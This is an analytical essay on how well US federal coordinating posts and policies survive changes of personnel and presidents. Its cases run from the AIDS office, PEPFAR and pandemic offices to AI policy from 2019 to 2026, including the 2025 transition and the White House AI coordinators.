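Bill Clinton promised an AIDS czar during the 1992 campaign and in June 1993 named Kristine Gebbie, a nurse who had run state health agencies in Oregon and Washington. The new Office of National AIDS Policy had no statutory basis, few staff and no grants to award. AIDS groups soon complained that Gebbie had too little influence, and she resigned after about a year.

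AIDS groups found it much easier to stop an announced closure of the White House AIDS office than to get a vacancy there filled. In February 2001 George W. Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, told a newspaper that the office would close. The White House took this back within hours, and Bush appointed a director that spring. In January 2017 Barack Obama's last director left, and Donald Trump didn't name another. Six members of the president's HIV advisory council resigned in protest that June, and Trump dismissed the rest in December. The office stayed empty until Joe Biden appointed Harold Phillips in June 2021.

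The largest new domestic HIV policy of the period began during that vacancy. In February 2019 Trump announced a plan to cut new infections by 75 percent in five years and 90 percent in ten. The Department of Health and Human Services ran it, Congress funded it, and Biden kept it. Cybersecurity agencies rarely started policies of this size without a White House coordinator, but nearly all the domestic HIV agencies belong to one department, so its secretary could coordinate them. The results have fallen far short of the target. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that annual infections fell by about 12 percent between 2018 and 2022.

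Phillips's office published a national strategy in December 2021 that ran through 2025, but nobody was in place to write the next one. The health research organization KFF listed the AIDS post as vacant in May 2025, and its *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed it as vacant on November 10, 2026.

### PEPFAR

Congress created PEPFAR in 2003 under a Global AIDS Coordinator, a Senate-confirmed State Department official with the rank of ambassador. The coordinator divides the money among the agencies that do the work, a much stronger power than the drug czar's budget certification. The program has worked in more than 50 countries and saved an estimated 26 million lives, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2026).

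Even this post has often lacked a confirmed holder. Deborah Birx left it for the White House coronavirus task force in February 2020, and PEPFAR then had an acting coordinator for two years (Devex, *Biden's PEPFAR pick pledges 'respectful partnership' with local leaders*). The Senate confirmed John Nkengasong on May 5, 2022 (U.S. Department of State, *U.S. Senate Confirms Dr. John Nkengasong as U.S. Global AIDS Coordinator*, 2022). He left when Trump returned to office. Trump took nearly a year and a half to nominate a successor, Johnny Figueroa (Jerving, *New Leader for PEPFAR*, 2026), and the Senate had not confirmed Figueroa by November 10, 2026. PEPFAR has therefore had a confirmed coordinator at work for less than three of the nearly seven years since February 2020.

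The two gaps had different consequences. During the first, the pandemic disrupted HIV services, but neither Trump nor Biden tried to close the program. In January 2025 Trump ordered a review of foreign aid, and a stop-work order froze PEPFAR's services, including the supply of HIV drugs. On February 1 a waiver let treatment, testing and the protection of newborns resume. It allowed PrEP, the drugs that prevent infection, only for pregnant and breastfeeding women, so others already taking it lost their supply.

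The administration then dissolved the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had handled 60 percent of PEPFAR's spending in individual countries. The administration had canceled 71 percent of the 379 global health awards that KFF identified as including HIV work. In a later survey of almost 170 organizations that PEPFAR had funded, respondents reported that more than 1,700 HIV service sites had closed entirely.

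None of this required a new statute. PEPFAR's latest reauthorization expired on March 25, 2025, but the program is permanent law except for eight time-limited provisions. Devex remarked that hardly anyone in Washington seemed to notice the deadline.

Congress also kept funding PEPFAR. Friends of the Global Fight (2026), an advocacy group, puts the program's appropriation at $4.725 billion for fiscal 2025 and $4.634 billion for 2026. KFF's totals are slightly higher but also show a cut of only about 2 percent since 2024. In July 2025 Republican senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending cancellations Trump had requested.

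But an appropriation helps patients only if officials spend it. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court let the government cancel some expiring global health funds, and that large sums Congress had approved were still unspent in September 2026. When drug grants were at risk, sheriffs and police chiefs in every state could complain, but most people who depend on PEPFAR live in Africa and can't vote in American elections.

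The administration argues that the program still works. Jeremy Lewin, who heads foreign assistance at the State Department, called its first results since the changes "very, very good" (Miolene, 2026, *Real PEPFAR figures show decline*). He had a point about treatment. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar, 2026) reports that 20.3 million people were on HIV drugs in July to September 2025, compared with 20.4 million a year earlier.

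That total changes slowly, however, because almost everyone in it was already on treatment. New enrollments fell by 16 percent, or about 74,000 people, which is less than half a percent of the total. Effects on prevention appear sooner. The number of people starting PrEP fell by 41 percent and the number tested for HIV by 17 percent. A program for teenage girls and young women reported an 86 percent drop, but the State Department had made that reporting optional, so some of the drop may reflect missing reports. The department released no results for the previous three quarters.

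PEPFAR's new direction is also a deliberate policy with some support abroad. Under five-year agreements, countries are to take over more of the cost and the work. Smart's *After US aid upheaval* reports that when the acting coordinator, Jeff Graham, explained the plan at a conference in July 2026, governments and local organizations welcomed having more control but doubted that they would have enough money and staff. The published data can't yet show whether services can survive the handover.

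### Ron Klain and Ebola

Obama appointed Ron Klain to coordinate the Ebola response on October 17, 2014. A Liberian visitor had died of the disease in Dallas, and two nurses had caught it. Klain was a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents, and Republicans objected that he had no medical experience. The White House wanted someone who could make agencies work together.

In four months, Klain oversaw an increase in the number of hospitals prepared to treat Ebola, from a handful to about 50, and helped win $5.4 billion in emergency funds from Congress. Klain, a special government employee, left in February 2015, and Obama did not replace him.

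Ron Klain's tenure as Ebola coordinator, often cited as the model of a successful czar, looks better than it was because of its timing. Doctors diagnosed only one more case in the United States after his appointment, and new cases in Liberia were already starting to fall. The emergency funding and the Ebola treatment hospitals are stronger evidence of his success, because they outlasted the scare. Klain also argued for a permanent White House pandemic team, and the Obama administration set one up on the National Security Council staff as the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense.

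The directorate's staff wrote a plan for the next administration, informally called the pandemic playbook, that listed the questions to ask and the agencies to call at each stage of an outbreak. They briefed Trump's officials on it during his first year, but Politico reported that it was "thrown onto a shelf", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*.

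### The dispute over the 2018 merger

Trump initially kept the directorate under Timothy Ziemer, a retired admiral who had run the US malaria program. Ziemer left on May 8, 2018, the day the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak. That same month, John Bolton abolished the cybersecurity coordinator's post and merged Ziemer's directorate with those for arms control and for terrorism using weapons of mass destruction.

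The merger became a political issue when COVID-19 arrived. In the Washington Post in March 2020, Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, argued that closing it had cost the government a team responsible for spotting outbreaks early and pushing agencies to move faster. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, denied in the same newspaper that anyone had dissolved the office. He wrote that the NSC staff had grown too large under Obama and that the three subjects overlapped, so combining them made the team stronger. Cuts to the NSC had not affected the biodefense staff. The administration had published a national biodefense strategy in September 2018 and a global health security strategy in 2019.

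Several facts support Morrison's argument. NSC officials were among the first in the White House to press for action on the virus in January 2020, so the warning system worked. The worst early failure, the CDC's faulty test, happened in a laboratory. In October 2019, 17 months after the merger, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, where Cameron then worked, co-published the index.

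That ranking poorly predicted how countries coped, though, which weakens it as a defense of the merger. The health department had also rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2019, and the draft report on the exercise described confusion over which agency was in charge, a question that a coordinator's job is to settle. After the merger the White House still had biodefense specialists but no senior official who dealt only with disease.

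Cameron's criticism is therefore strongest on seniority and speed. A dedicated senior director might have pushed regulators to let other laboratories make tests a few weeks sooner, which could have mattered a great deal in February 2020. But the dedicated directorate still existed when officials set the playbook aside, and a president who played down the virus in public might have ignored Ziemer as well. The merger probably slowed the response somewhat without being a main cause of its failure.

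Biden restored the directorate on his first day and brought Cameron back to run it.

### Birx, Zients and Jha

Birx became the White House coronavirus response coordinator in February 2020, under a task force led by Vice President Mike Pence. Her appointment gave the White House an experienced epidemic coordinator but took PEPFAR's leader away from the program. She spent the second half of the year visiting more than 40 states to press governors on masks and testing, while Trump increasingly took advice from Scott Atlas, a radiologist who opposed many restrictions. Birx remained coordinator but, like Cairncross at ONCD, had little power without the president's confidence. She left government after Biden took office (WTOP, 2021).

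Biden created a new coordinator's post by executive order on January 20, 2021, and gave it to Jeff Zients, a businessman and former budget official. Zients had the president's support and a large budget, and ran the national vaccination campaign. The vaccines came from Operation Warp Speed, a program that Trump's health and defense departments had started in 2020. Its contracts and many of its staff carried over, which probably mattered more for continuity than either coordinator.

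Ashish Jha, a physician and public health dean, succeeded Zients in April 2022. Congressional leaders had dropped $15.6 billion for COVID-19 from a spending bill the month before, and in September the government suspended its free home tests by mail for lack of funds. Jha left in June 2023, a month after the public health emergency ended, and Biden did not appoint another COVID-19 coordinator.

### A pandemic office by statute

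Congress had tried to end the cycle with the PREVENT Pandemics Act, part of a spending law that Biden signed on December 29, 2022. The act established OPPR in the Executive Office of the President, with a director whom the president appoints without Senate confirmation. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the director mainly advises on pandemics and other biological threats and supports coordination across the government, and is also the president's principal adviser on the subject.

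Biden took almost seven months to appoint the office's first director, Paul Friedrichs. Friedrichs, a retired Air Force major general and combat surgeon, had recently taken over the NSC's health security work, according to *White House launches Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. Estimates of the office's staff at its height range from 15 to a little over 20. It led the domestic response to bird flu and a new strain of mpox, and mapped government spending on vaccines, drugs and tests for future outbreaks. Until January 20, 2025, it also held regular meetings where agencies shared their plans, according to *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*.

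Sources disagree about who ran OPPR next. KFF listed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, as its director in May 2025, and NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* also describes him as its appointed leader. A former co-leader of the office writes in Think Global Health that early news reports were wrong and that Parker was a senior director at the NSC who never held the OPPR job. This account is more specific and probably right. Six staff members remained at OPPR when Trump took office, and all had left by the end of June 2025. Parker resigned in July, which left the NSC's biosecurity team empty too.

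The office was still vacant in June 2026, when KFF again listed it without a director. By then the country had had a record measles outbreak, hantavirus had broken out on a cruise ship, and Ebola was spreading quickly in Congo. In early July the White House put Sara Brenner, a physician and senior adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., in charge of OPPR. Brenner was on loan from the health department and had no staff, and a former official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office alone. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC at about the same time.

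Brenner had held the OPPR post for less than five months, and it may never have been a full-time job, when the administration gave her a second one. On November 30 she became acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* reported the move without mentioning a replacement at OPPR. Brenner may keep both titles, as Clayton has kept three, but running the FDA leaves little time for OPPR.

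The White House says three of its policy councils, including the NSC, handle pandemic preparedness together with the agencies. A president can reasonably prefer this arrangement, and although the statute requires an office, it can't easily make a president staff it. But one of the administration's own policies has suffered. In 2025 Trump restricted "gain-of-function" research, which can make germs more dangerous, and gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to issue new guidelines. The guidelines had not appeared by July 2026. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible "keep turning over". Trump wanted this policy, so hostility to a predecessor's work cannot explain the delay.

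OPPR must also report to Congress. When Biden's White House opened the office, it listed two required reports, a review of preparedness every two years and a longer-range outlook every five. It is unclear whether Friedrichs's team delivered the first review before leaving. The office was empty from the end of June 2025 until July 2026, so it is hard to see who could have been working on the next one. In July 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) filed records requests to find out which pandemic plans the government was following.

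### What the coordinators left behind

Pandemic plans have survived as documents, but officials have not reliably followed them. Trump's first administration set aside Obama's playbook. Staff at the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) wrote a new one and passed it to the National Security Council as their office lost its staff in 2025. One former official thought that Trump's staff had at least taken it out, but didn't know how closely they were following it.

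The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of drugs and medical supplies, is older than any of the pandemic coordinators and has outlived most of them, but its supplies have not been maintained as reliably. The government handed out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them, so it had only about 12 million usable ones in early 2020. Think Global Health credits OPPR with expanding the stockpile again. Much of this work depends on a less visible body in the health department that decides which vaccines, drugs and tests the country needs. The department set it up in 2006, Congress wrote it into law in 2019, and its senior officials still meet regularly, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026). ASPR runs the body, so its account is naturally favorable. Regular meetings also don't guarantee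 steady investment. In August 2025 the department canceled about $500 million in projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 shots.

The hospitals prepared for Ebola under Klain are the best example of trained staff remaining in place. Congress's Ebola money paid for regional treatment centers and a national training program, and in February 2020 one of those hospitals, in Nebraska, took in Americans evacuated from a cruise ship with COVID-19 on board. The money also paid for disease surveillance abroad, but those results were less lasting. As the money ran down in early 2018, the CDC planned to cut back in 39 of 49 countries, until Congress provided some regular funding.

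Domestic disease surveillance had a similar gap. During the pandemic, the government required hospitals to report their COVID-19 patients and beds as a condition of taking part in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. The requirement expired in April 2024, and many hospitals stopped reporting. The Medicare agency then issued a permanent requirement, which took effect that November.

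| Case | The post exists | The rule is in force | Staff and money remain | The practice continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House AIDS office | In name: vacant 2017 to 2021 and again by May 2025 | No: last strategy ended in 2025 | In the health agencies, not the White House | Partly: the 2019 initiative outlasted Trump's first term |
| PEPFAR | Yes, with an acting coordinator | Yes, apart from eight expired provisions | Money mostly approved but not all spent; USAID gone | Treatment yes, prevention much reduced |
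| Ebola coordinator and NSC directorate | Coordinator left in 2015; directorate merged in 2018, restored in 2021, empty by July 2025 | No binding rule; officials shelved the playbook | Hospital centers remained; surveillance money ran down | Partly |
| COVID-19 coordinators | No: ended in June 2023 | Mostly expired with the emergency | Moved to agencies | Hospital reporting resumed after six months |
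| OPPR | Yes, but perhaps without a working director | Yes | About 20 staff, then none, then one | Little sign of it |

The COVID-19 row looks worse than it should because the emergency had ended. The OPPR row is more troubling because Congress designed the office for the years between emergencies, but the White House filled it only after several outbreaks had begun.

Hospital reporting is also the closest of these practices to an AI safety commitment, because it requires private organizations to disclose information they might prefer to withhold. The reporting resumed because a permanent agency could make it a condition of federal payments that hospitals need. An AI company that stopped submitting its models under the 2026 accord would lose no federal payments.

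## What survived of federal AI policy when the presidency changed in 2025

When Joe Biden took office in 2021, he kept nearly all of Donald Trump's AI policies. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office in 2025. That ended the duties it placed on AI companies, but Trump's budget office kept most of the rules Biden's officials had written for how federal agencies use AI.

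### What Biden inherited

Trump signed two AI orders in his first term. In February 2019 he told agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets and asked NIST, the government's standards agency, to plan technical standards. In December 2020 he set principles, such as accuracy and accountability, for agencies' own use of AI and required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI systems.

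Congress passed two AI laws within weeks of the second order. The AI in Government Act required OMB, the White House budget office, to write guidance for agencies on using AI. The National AI Initiative Act created an office inside the White House science office to coordinate AI research, and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. The second law was part of the defense act that also created the position of national cyber director.

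Biden left both of Trump's executive orders on AI in force. Trump's staff had opened the National AI Initiative Office about a week before the 2021 inauguration, and its first director, Lynne Parker, stayed until August 2022. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

OMB was much slower. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) recounts that OMB had still written no guidance by 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act, which also made Trump's inventories a statutory duty. Trump's OMB had only three weeks to act on the original instruction, but Biden's took more than three years, and the statutory duty didn't get the work done until a president cared about it.

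### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and gave much of the safety work to OMB and the Commerce Department. The order also created a White House AI Council of 28 senior officials, chaired by his deputy chief of staff for policy (Federal Register, 2023). Bruce Reed held that post and had many other responsibilities. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser, did much of the AI work. No statute established either post, and both men left with Biden.

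The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump did so on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked 77 other orders and memoranda. Its opening section, where he gave his reasons, covers diversity programs, immigration and climate policy but not AI. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* thought the "broad strokes" of Biden's order resembled Trump's own first-term orders.

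Three days after taking office, Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI actions. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any that got in the way of American "global AI dominance", and gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos on AI.

Trump left some of Biden's AI policy in place at first. The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* that two orders from Biden's last week, on data centers and cybersecurity, were still in force. Trump revoked the data center order in July 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code, and signed his own, which also offered federal land to developers.

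### Reports on large training runs

Biden's strictest requirement applied to companies building the largest models. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supply, to direct the Commerce Department to make them report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

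Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office, and his revocation of Biden's AI order removed the instruction behind it. The proposal seems to have gone no further.

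The legal basis for the AI reporting duty was open to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to help the government obtain goods and that Biden had stretched it to collect information. Commerce could reasonably reply that it already used the act to survey industry and had written the AI duty as an amendment to its survey regulations. No court had to decide the question.

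Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. He relied on emergency powers against foreign hackers, which Trump had extended to cloud companies on the last full day of his first term. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that the emergency remained in effect. A later president could therefore order the cloud reports again without new legislation.

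Part of the aim has since returned in voluntary form. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

### Agencies' own use of AI

Biden's order also told OMB to write the guidance that Congress had been waiting for. OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on March 28, 2024. Trump's OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) on April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline. The rules changed much less than the titles suggest.

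| Rule | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency; at smaller ones, grade 15 or above | Every agency; at smaller ones, grade 14 or above |
| AI governance board at large agencies | Deputy secretary in the chair, meeting at least twice a year | Deputy secretary in the chair, no set number of meetings |
| Inventory of AI uses | Every year | Every year |
| Compliance plan | Every two years until 2036 | Every two years until 2036 |
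| Uses under the strictest rules | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | April 2026 |

At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), so Trump's OMB inherited these officers as well as existing rules.

The minimum practices apply when AI is a main basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety, such as a medical diagnosis or a parole ruling. An agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterward, train the staff who operate it and ensure a human can step in. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal, when appropriate, and users and the public must have a way to give feedback. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using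 the system. Small pilot programs are exempt, and a chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

The cuts fell mostly on protections against unequal treatment. Biden had told OMB to make agencies look for and reduce disparate impacts, consult the public and tell people when the government was using AI. Under the 2025 memo, agencies must still describe any plans to deal with "unlawful discrimination" when they assess a system, but telling people about the use of AI is not a minimum practice. Equity officials lost their guaranteed seats on the governance boards, while civil rights officials kept theirs. The list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact no longer includes election systems or, as Friedler and Selbst note, a wide range of education uses, such as cheating-detection software.

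Friedler and Selbst still find the continuity more striking than the differences. Friedler helped write the Biden memo and has some reason to see its influence in the memo that followed, but Brookings reached the same conclusion, and the two texts support it. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, saw a growing consensus on good practice.

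OMB also had less freedom than Trump's order implied. It acknowledged in a footnote that the AI in Government Act required it to issue the memo, so Trump's officials could rewrite the guidance but could not lawfully leave agencies without any.

The requirements changed less on paper than in practice. Biden's minimum practices had been binding for only four months when Trump's OMB rescinded them and gave agencies another year to comply with the new version. An agency that had put off testing its systems could therefore wait until 16 months after the original deadline.

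### Screening DNA orders

Biden's order also dealt with the risk that AI could help someone design a dangerous germ. Making one would probably require synthetic DNA, which laboratories commonly buy from commercial suppliers. Biden asked the White House science office for a framework under which suppliers would check both the customer and the genetic sequence. Suppliers did not have to follow it, but agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that did. The science office published the framework in April 2024, and the funding condition was due to start a year later.

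Trump repeated Biden's demand for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. His May 2025 order restricting gain-of-function research also gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace Biden's screening framework. The order's guidelines had still not appeared in July 2026, and federally funded laboratories were waiting for them.

### Chip exports

The Commerce Department issued the limits on selling AI chips abroad under a 2018 act that lets it restrict exports for national security, so they did not depend on Biden's AI order. In October 2022 it blocked sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them, and it tightened the limits a year later. Trump's first administration had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made with American technology, so Republicans had little reason to object.

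A week before Biden left office, Commerce added a far broader rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It capped chip sales to most countries and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Many companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The older limits on chip exports to China remained in place, although Trump has made exceptions to them. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Sales of newer Nvidia chips to China remained prohibited.

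### The national security memorandum

Biden left military and intelligence uses of AI out of the OMB rules and covered them in National Security Memorandum 25, which he signed in October 2024. A companion framework banned some uses, such as removing human control from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days. Memorandum 25 remained in force for more than 16 months.

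Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI on June 5, 2026 (Office of the Federal Register, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" and directs agencies to adopt the newest commercial models quickly and from several suppliers. Their contracts must ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system the military depends on, and agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy.

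Agencies must still test AI systems and make sure people can monitor and correct them. Trump also prohibits using AI to censor speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. The public text has no list of banned uses like Biden's, but a classified annex that was to follow may contain one.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, goes further and accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Its headline overstates what happened to the testing rules but is fair about the banned uses, at least in the public text.

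Biden's national security guidance ended the day Trump signed, but officials had until September 3 to write the governance rules that would replace it, which left a gap. Trump told them to stay as close as they appropriately could to OMB's April 2025 memo, which descended from Biden's order.

Trump also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, under Barack Obama, kept it through Trump's first term, and revised it under Biden in 2023.

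### The provisions side by side

| Provision | Legal basis | Responsible body | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI initiative office | Act of 2020 | White House science office | Kept in law |
| AI risk framework | Act of 2020 | NIST | Kept; Trump's 2025 AI plan called for edits |
| Yearly AI inventories | Trump's 2020 order, then an act of 2022 | Each agency, under OMB | Kept |
| Chief AI officers and minimum practices | Acts of 2020 and 2022 required guidance; Biden's order set much of the content | OMB and each agency | Rewritten, mostly kept |
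| Reports on large training runs | Biden's order, under the Defense Production Act | Commerce | Dropped |
| White House AI Council | Biden's order | White House | Dropped |
| DNA synthesis screening | Biden's order | White House science office and research funders | Replacement ordered, unfinished in July 2026 |
| Chip export limits of 2022 and 2023 | Commerce rules, under an act of 2018 | Commerce | Kept, with exceptions |
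| AI diffusion rule | Commerce rule, under the same act | Commerce | Dropped |
| National security memorandum | Presidential memorandum | White House, Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Replaced in June 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons directive | Pentagon directive | Pentagon | Kept; update ordered |

### Law, agencies or agreement

Congress required four of these eleven provisions, and all four survived: the AI office, the risk framework, the inventories and the OMB guidance. Where Congress had allowed an agency to act but not required it, Commerce kept the older chip limits but dropped the diffusion rule and the training reports. Of the four provisions that rested on presidential or departmental authority alone, only the Pentagon's directive stayed in place.

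Having a permanent agency in charge predicted a provision's survival less well, since Commerce ran three of the provisions and kept one. It may have mattered more for getting the work done. OMB produced its replacement memo in ten weeks, while the science office, which has far fewer staff, missed its DNA screening deadline by most of a year.

Agreement between the parties best explains which individual policies survived. Commerce kept one chip rule and dropped another under the same act. OMB kept testing and human oversight requirements but cut equity requirements from the same memo. The law and the agency were the same in each case, so neither can explain the differences.

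Inferring that the parties agreed on a policy because it survived would be circular, but some evidence of their positions predates the handover. Trump had ordered the inventories in 2020, his officials had restricted Huawei, and his party had promised to repeal Biden's order. DNA screening shows that agreement isn't enough to ensure continuity, though I would read the table differently if the science office had finished its work on time. It seems likely that agreement determines what a new president wants to keep, while a statute makes it harder to leave a gap in policy.

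### How little one transition can prove

Six of the eleven provisions survived, including all four that Congress required. If the six had been picked at random, the probability of including all four would be 21 in 462, or about 1 in 22, which looks like fair evidence that statutes protect policies. The evidence is weaker if the OMB guidance counts as dropped because Trump's officials rescinded the original memo. Then five provisions survived, including three of Congress's four, and a random pick of five would include at least three of them about one time in five.

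Both calculations also treat the eleven provisions as separate decisions, although one president and a few advisers made nearly all of them. Congress tends to legislate on AI where the parties already agree, which is the same complication as in Lewis's records of federal agencies.

Trump was also an unusual successor because several of the policies he inherited from Biden had grown out of his own first-term orders. A Republican with no AI record to defend might have kept fewer of them. The 2021 handover does not show whether this is true, because Biden objected to so little of the AI policy he inherited.

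## The White House AI coordinators and the federal testing center, 2025 to 2026

Since January 2025 the United States has had one president and four or five AI coordinators, depending on who is included. Trump's second term is a good case for studying the effects of coordinators' departures alone, because the president, who can revoke orders, has stayed the same. None of the administration's main AI policies ended when a coordinator left. But the departures left some work without anyone clearly responsible for it, and the federal testing center, which lost its leaders even faster, had stopped publishing by November 2026.

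| Person | Role in AI policy | Dates in that role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Special adviser for AI and crypto | January 2025 to March 2026 | Left, still advises Trump |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior AI policy adviser | January 2025 to June 2026 | Left |
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff and de facto coordinator | About March to November 2026 | Trump replaced her |
| Jay Clayton | Chair of the Super Intelligence Force | Since October 4, 2026 | In office |
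| Stephen Miller | Chief of staff, in the Force's reporting line | Since November 9, 2026 | In office |

### A part-time czar

Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, was a special government employee, limited to 130 working days a year. The law also bars such employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters that affect their own finances. Sacks sold holdings in some companies because of the job, according to *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* (Curi, 2026).

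Sacks left behind more policy than his part-time job might suggest, mostly because other people had the authority to adopt it. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 proposed actions, most of them assigned to particular agencies. In December Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026, the month Sacks left. Agencies can keep working through their parts of the plan without a czar, but the recommendations to Congress need someone to keep pushing them.

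Dean Ball, one of the plan's main drafters, had already left the White House science office in August 2025, after about four months there. Agencies had barely started on the plan when they lost a person who could have explained what its drafters meant.

Sacks kept much of his influence after giving up the title. Curi reports that he continued to talk to Trump and argue for light regulation, and that he remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Trump had appointed its first members on March 25, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

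### Six months without a czar

Nobody held the title of AI czar from late March until October 4. Krishnan "carried the torch" for Sacks inside the White House, in Curi's words, but left in June. He had worked with Kupor at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, in charge of coordinating the departments and agencies that work on AI.

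There is a good case for giving the job to a chief of staff, who sees the president every day, helps decide who else gets to, and can usually settle disputes between cabinet secretaries without asking him. Wiles could probably get things done much faster than Krishnan could.

But the arrangement depended entirely on Wiles. A chief of staff has the whole government to look after, and no rule requires her successor to take on AI as well. Her position also did not stop Trump from making important AI decisions without warning the officials concerned. He called off an order in May, and in September he declared that he was creating an "AI Force".

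### The order Trump signed at the second attempt

Bessent had pressed for the May order because of the new models' hacking abilities. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks objected.

Sacks had left the czar's job about two months earlier, and Cairncross had no warning even though he still held his post, so a prediction based on who held office would have been wrong.

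Sacks's victory lasted twelve days. On June 2, Trump signed a similar order that kept the voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government early. Sacks failed if he wanted to kill the order, but he may have succeeded in softening it, depending on how much the text changed in the meantime. Trump may also have had his own doubts, in which case Sacks would have been the last person to speak to him rather than the cause of the delay.

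The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary review of new models and set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse would collect flaws in one place so that the people responsible for the software could fix them before attackers found them.

The duty to act fell on cabinet secretaries, not White House staff. Bessent and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, both stayed in office well past the deadline, so they were still responsible for the tasks when Krishnan left the White House in June. This is probably the main reason the review went ahead. If the president had given the job to a White House adviser, he would have had to reassign it within weeks.

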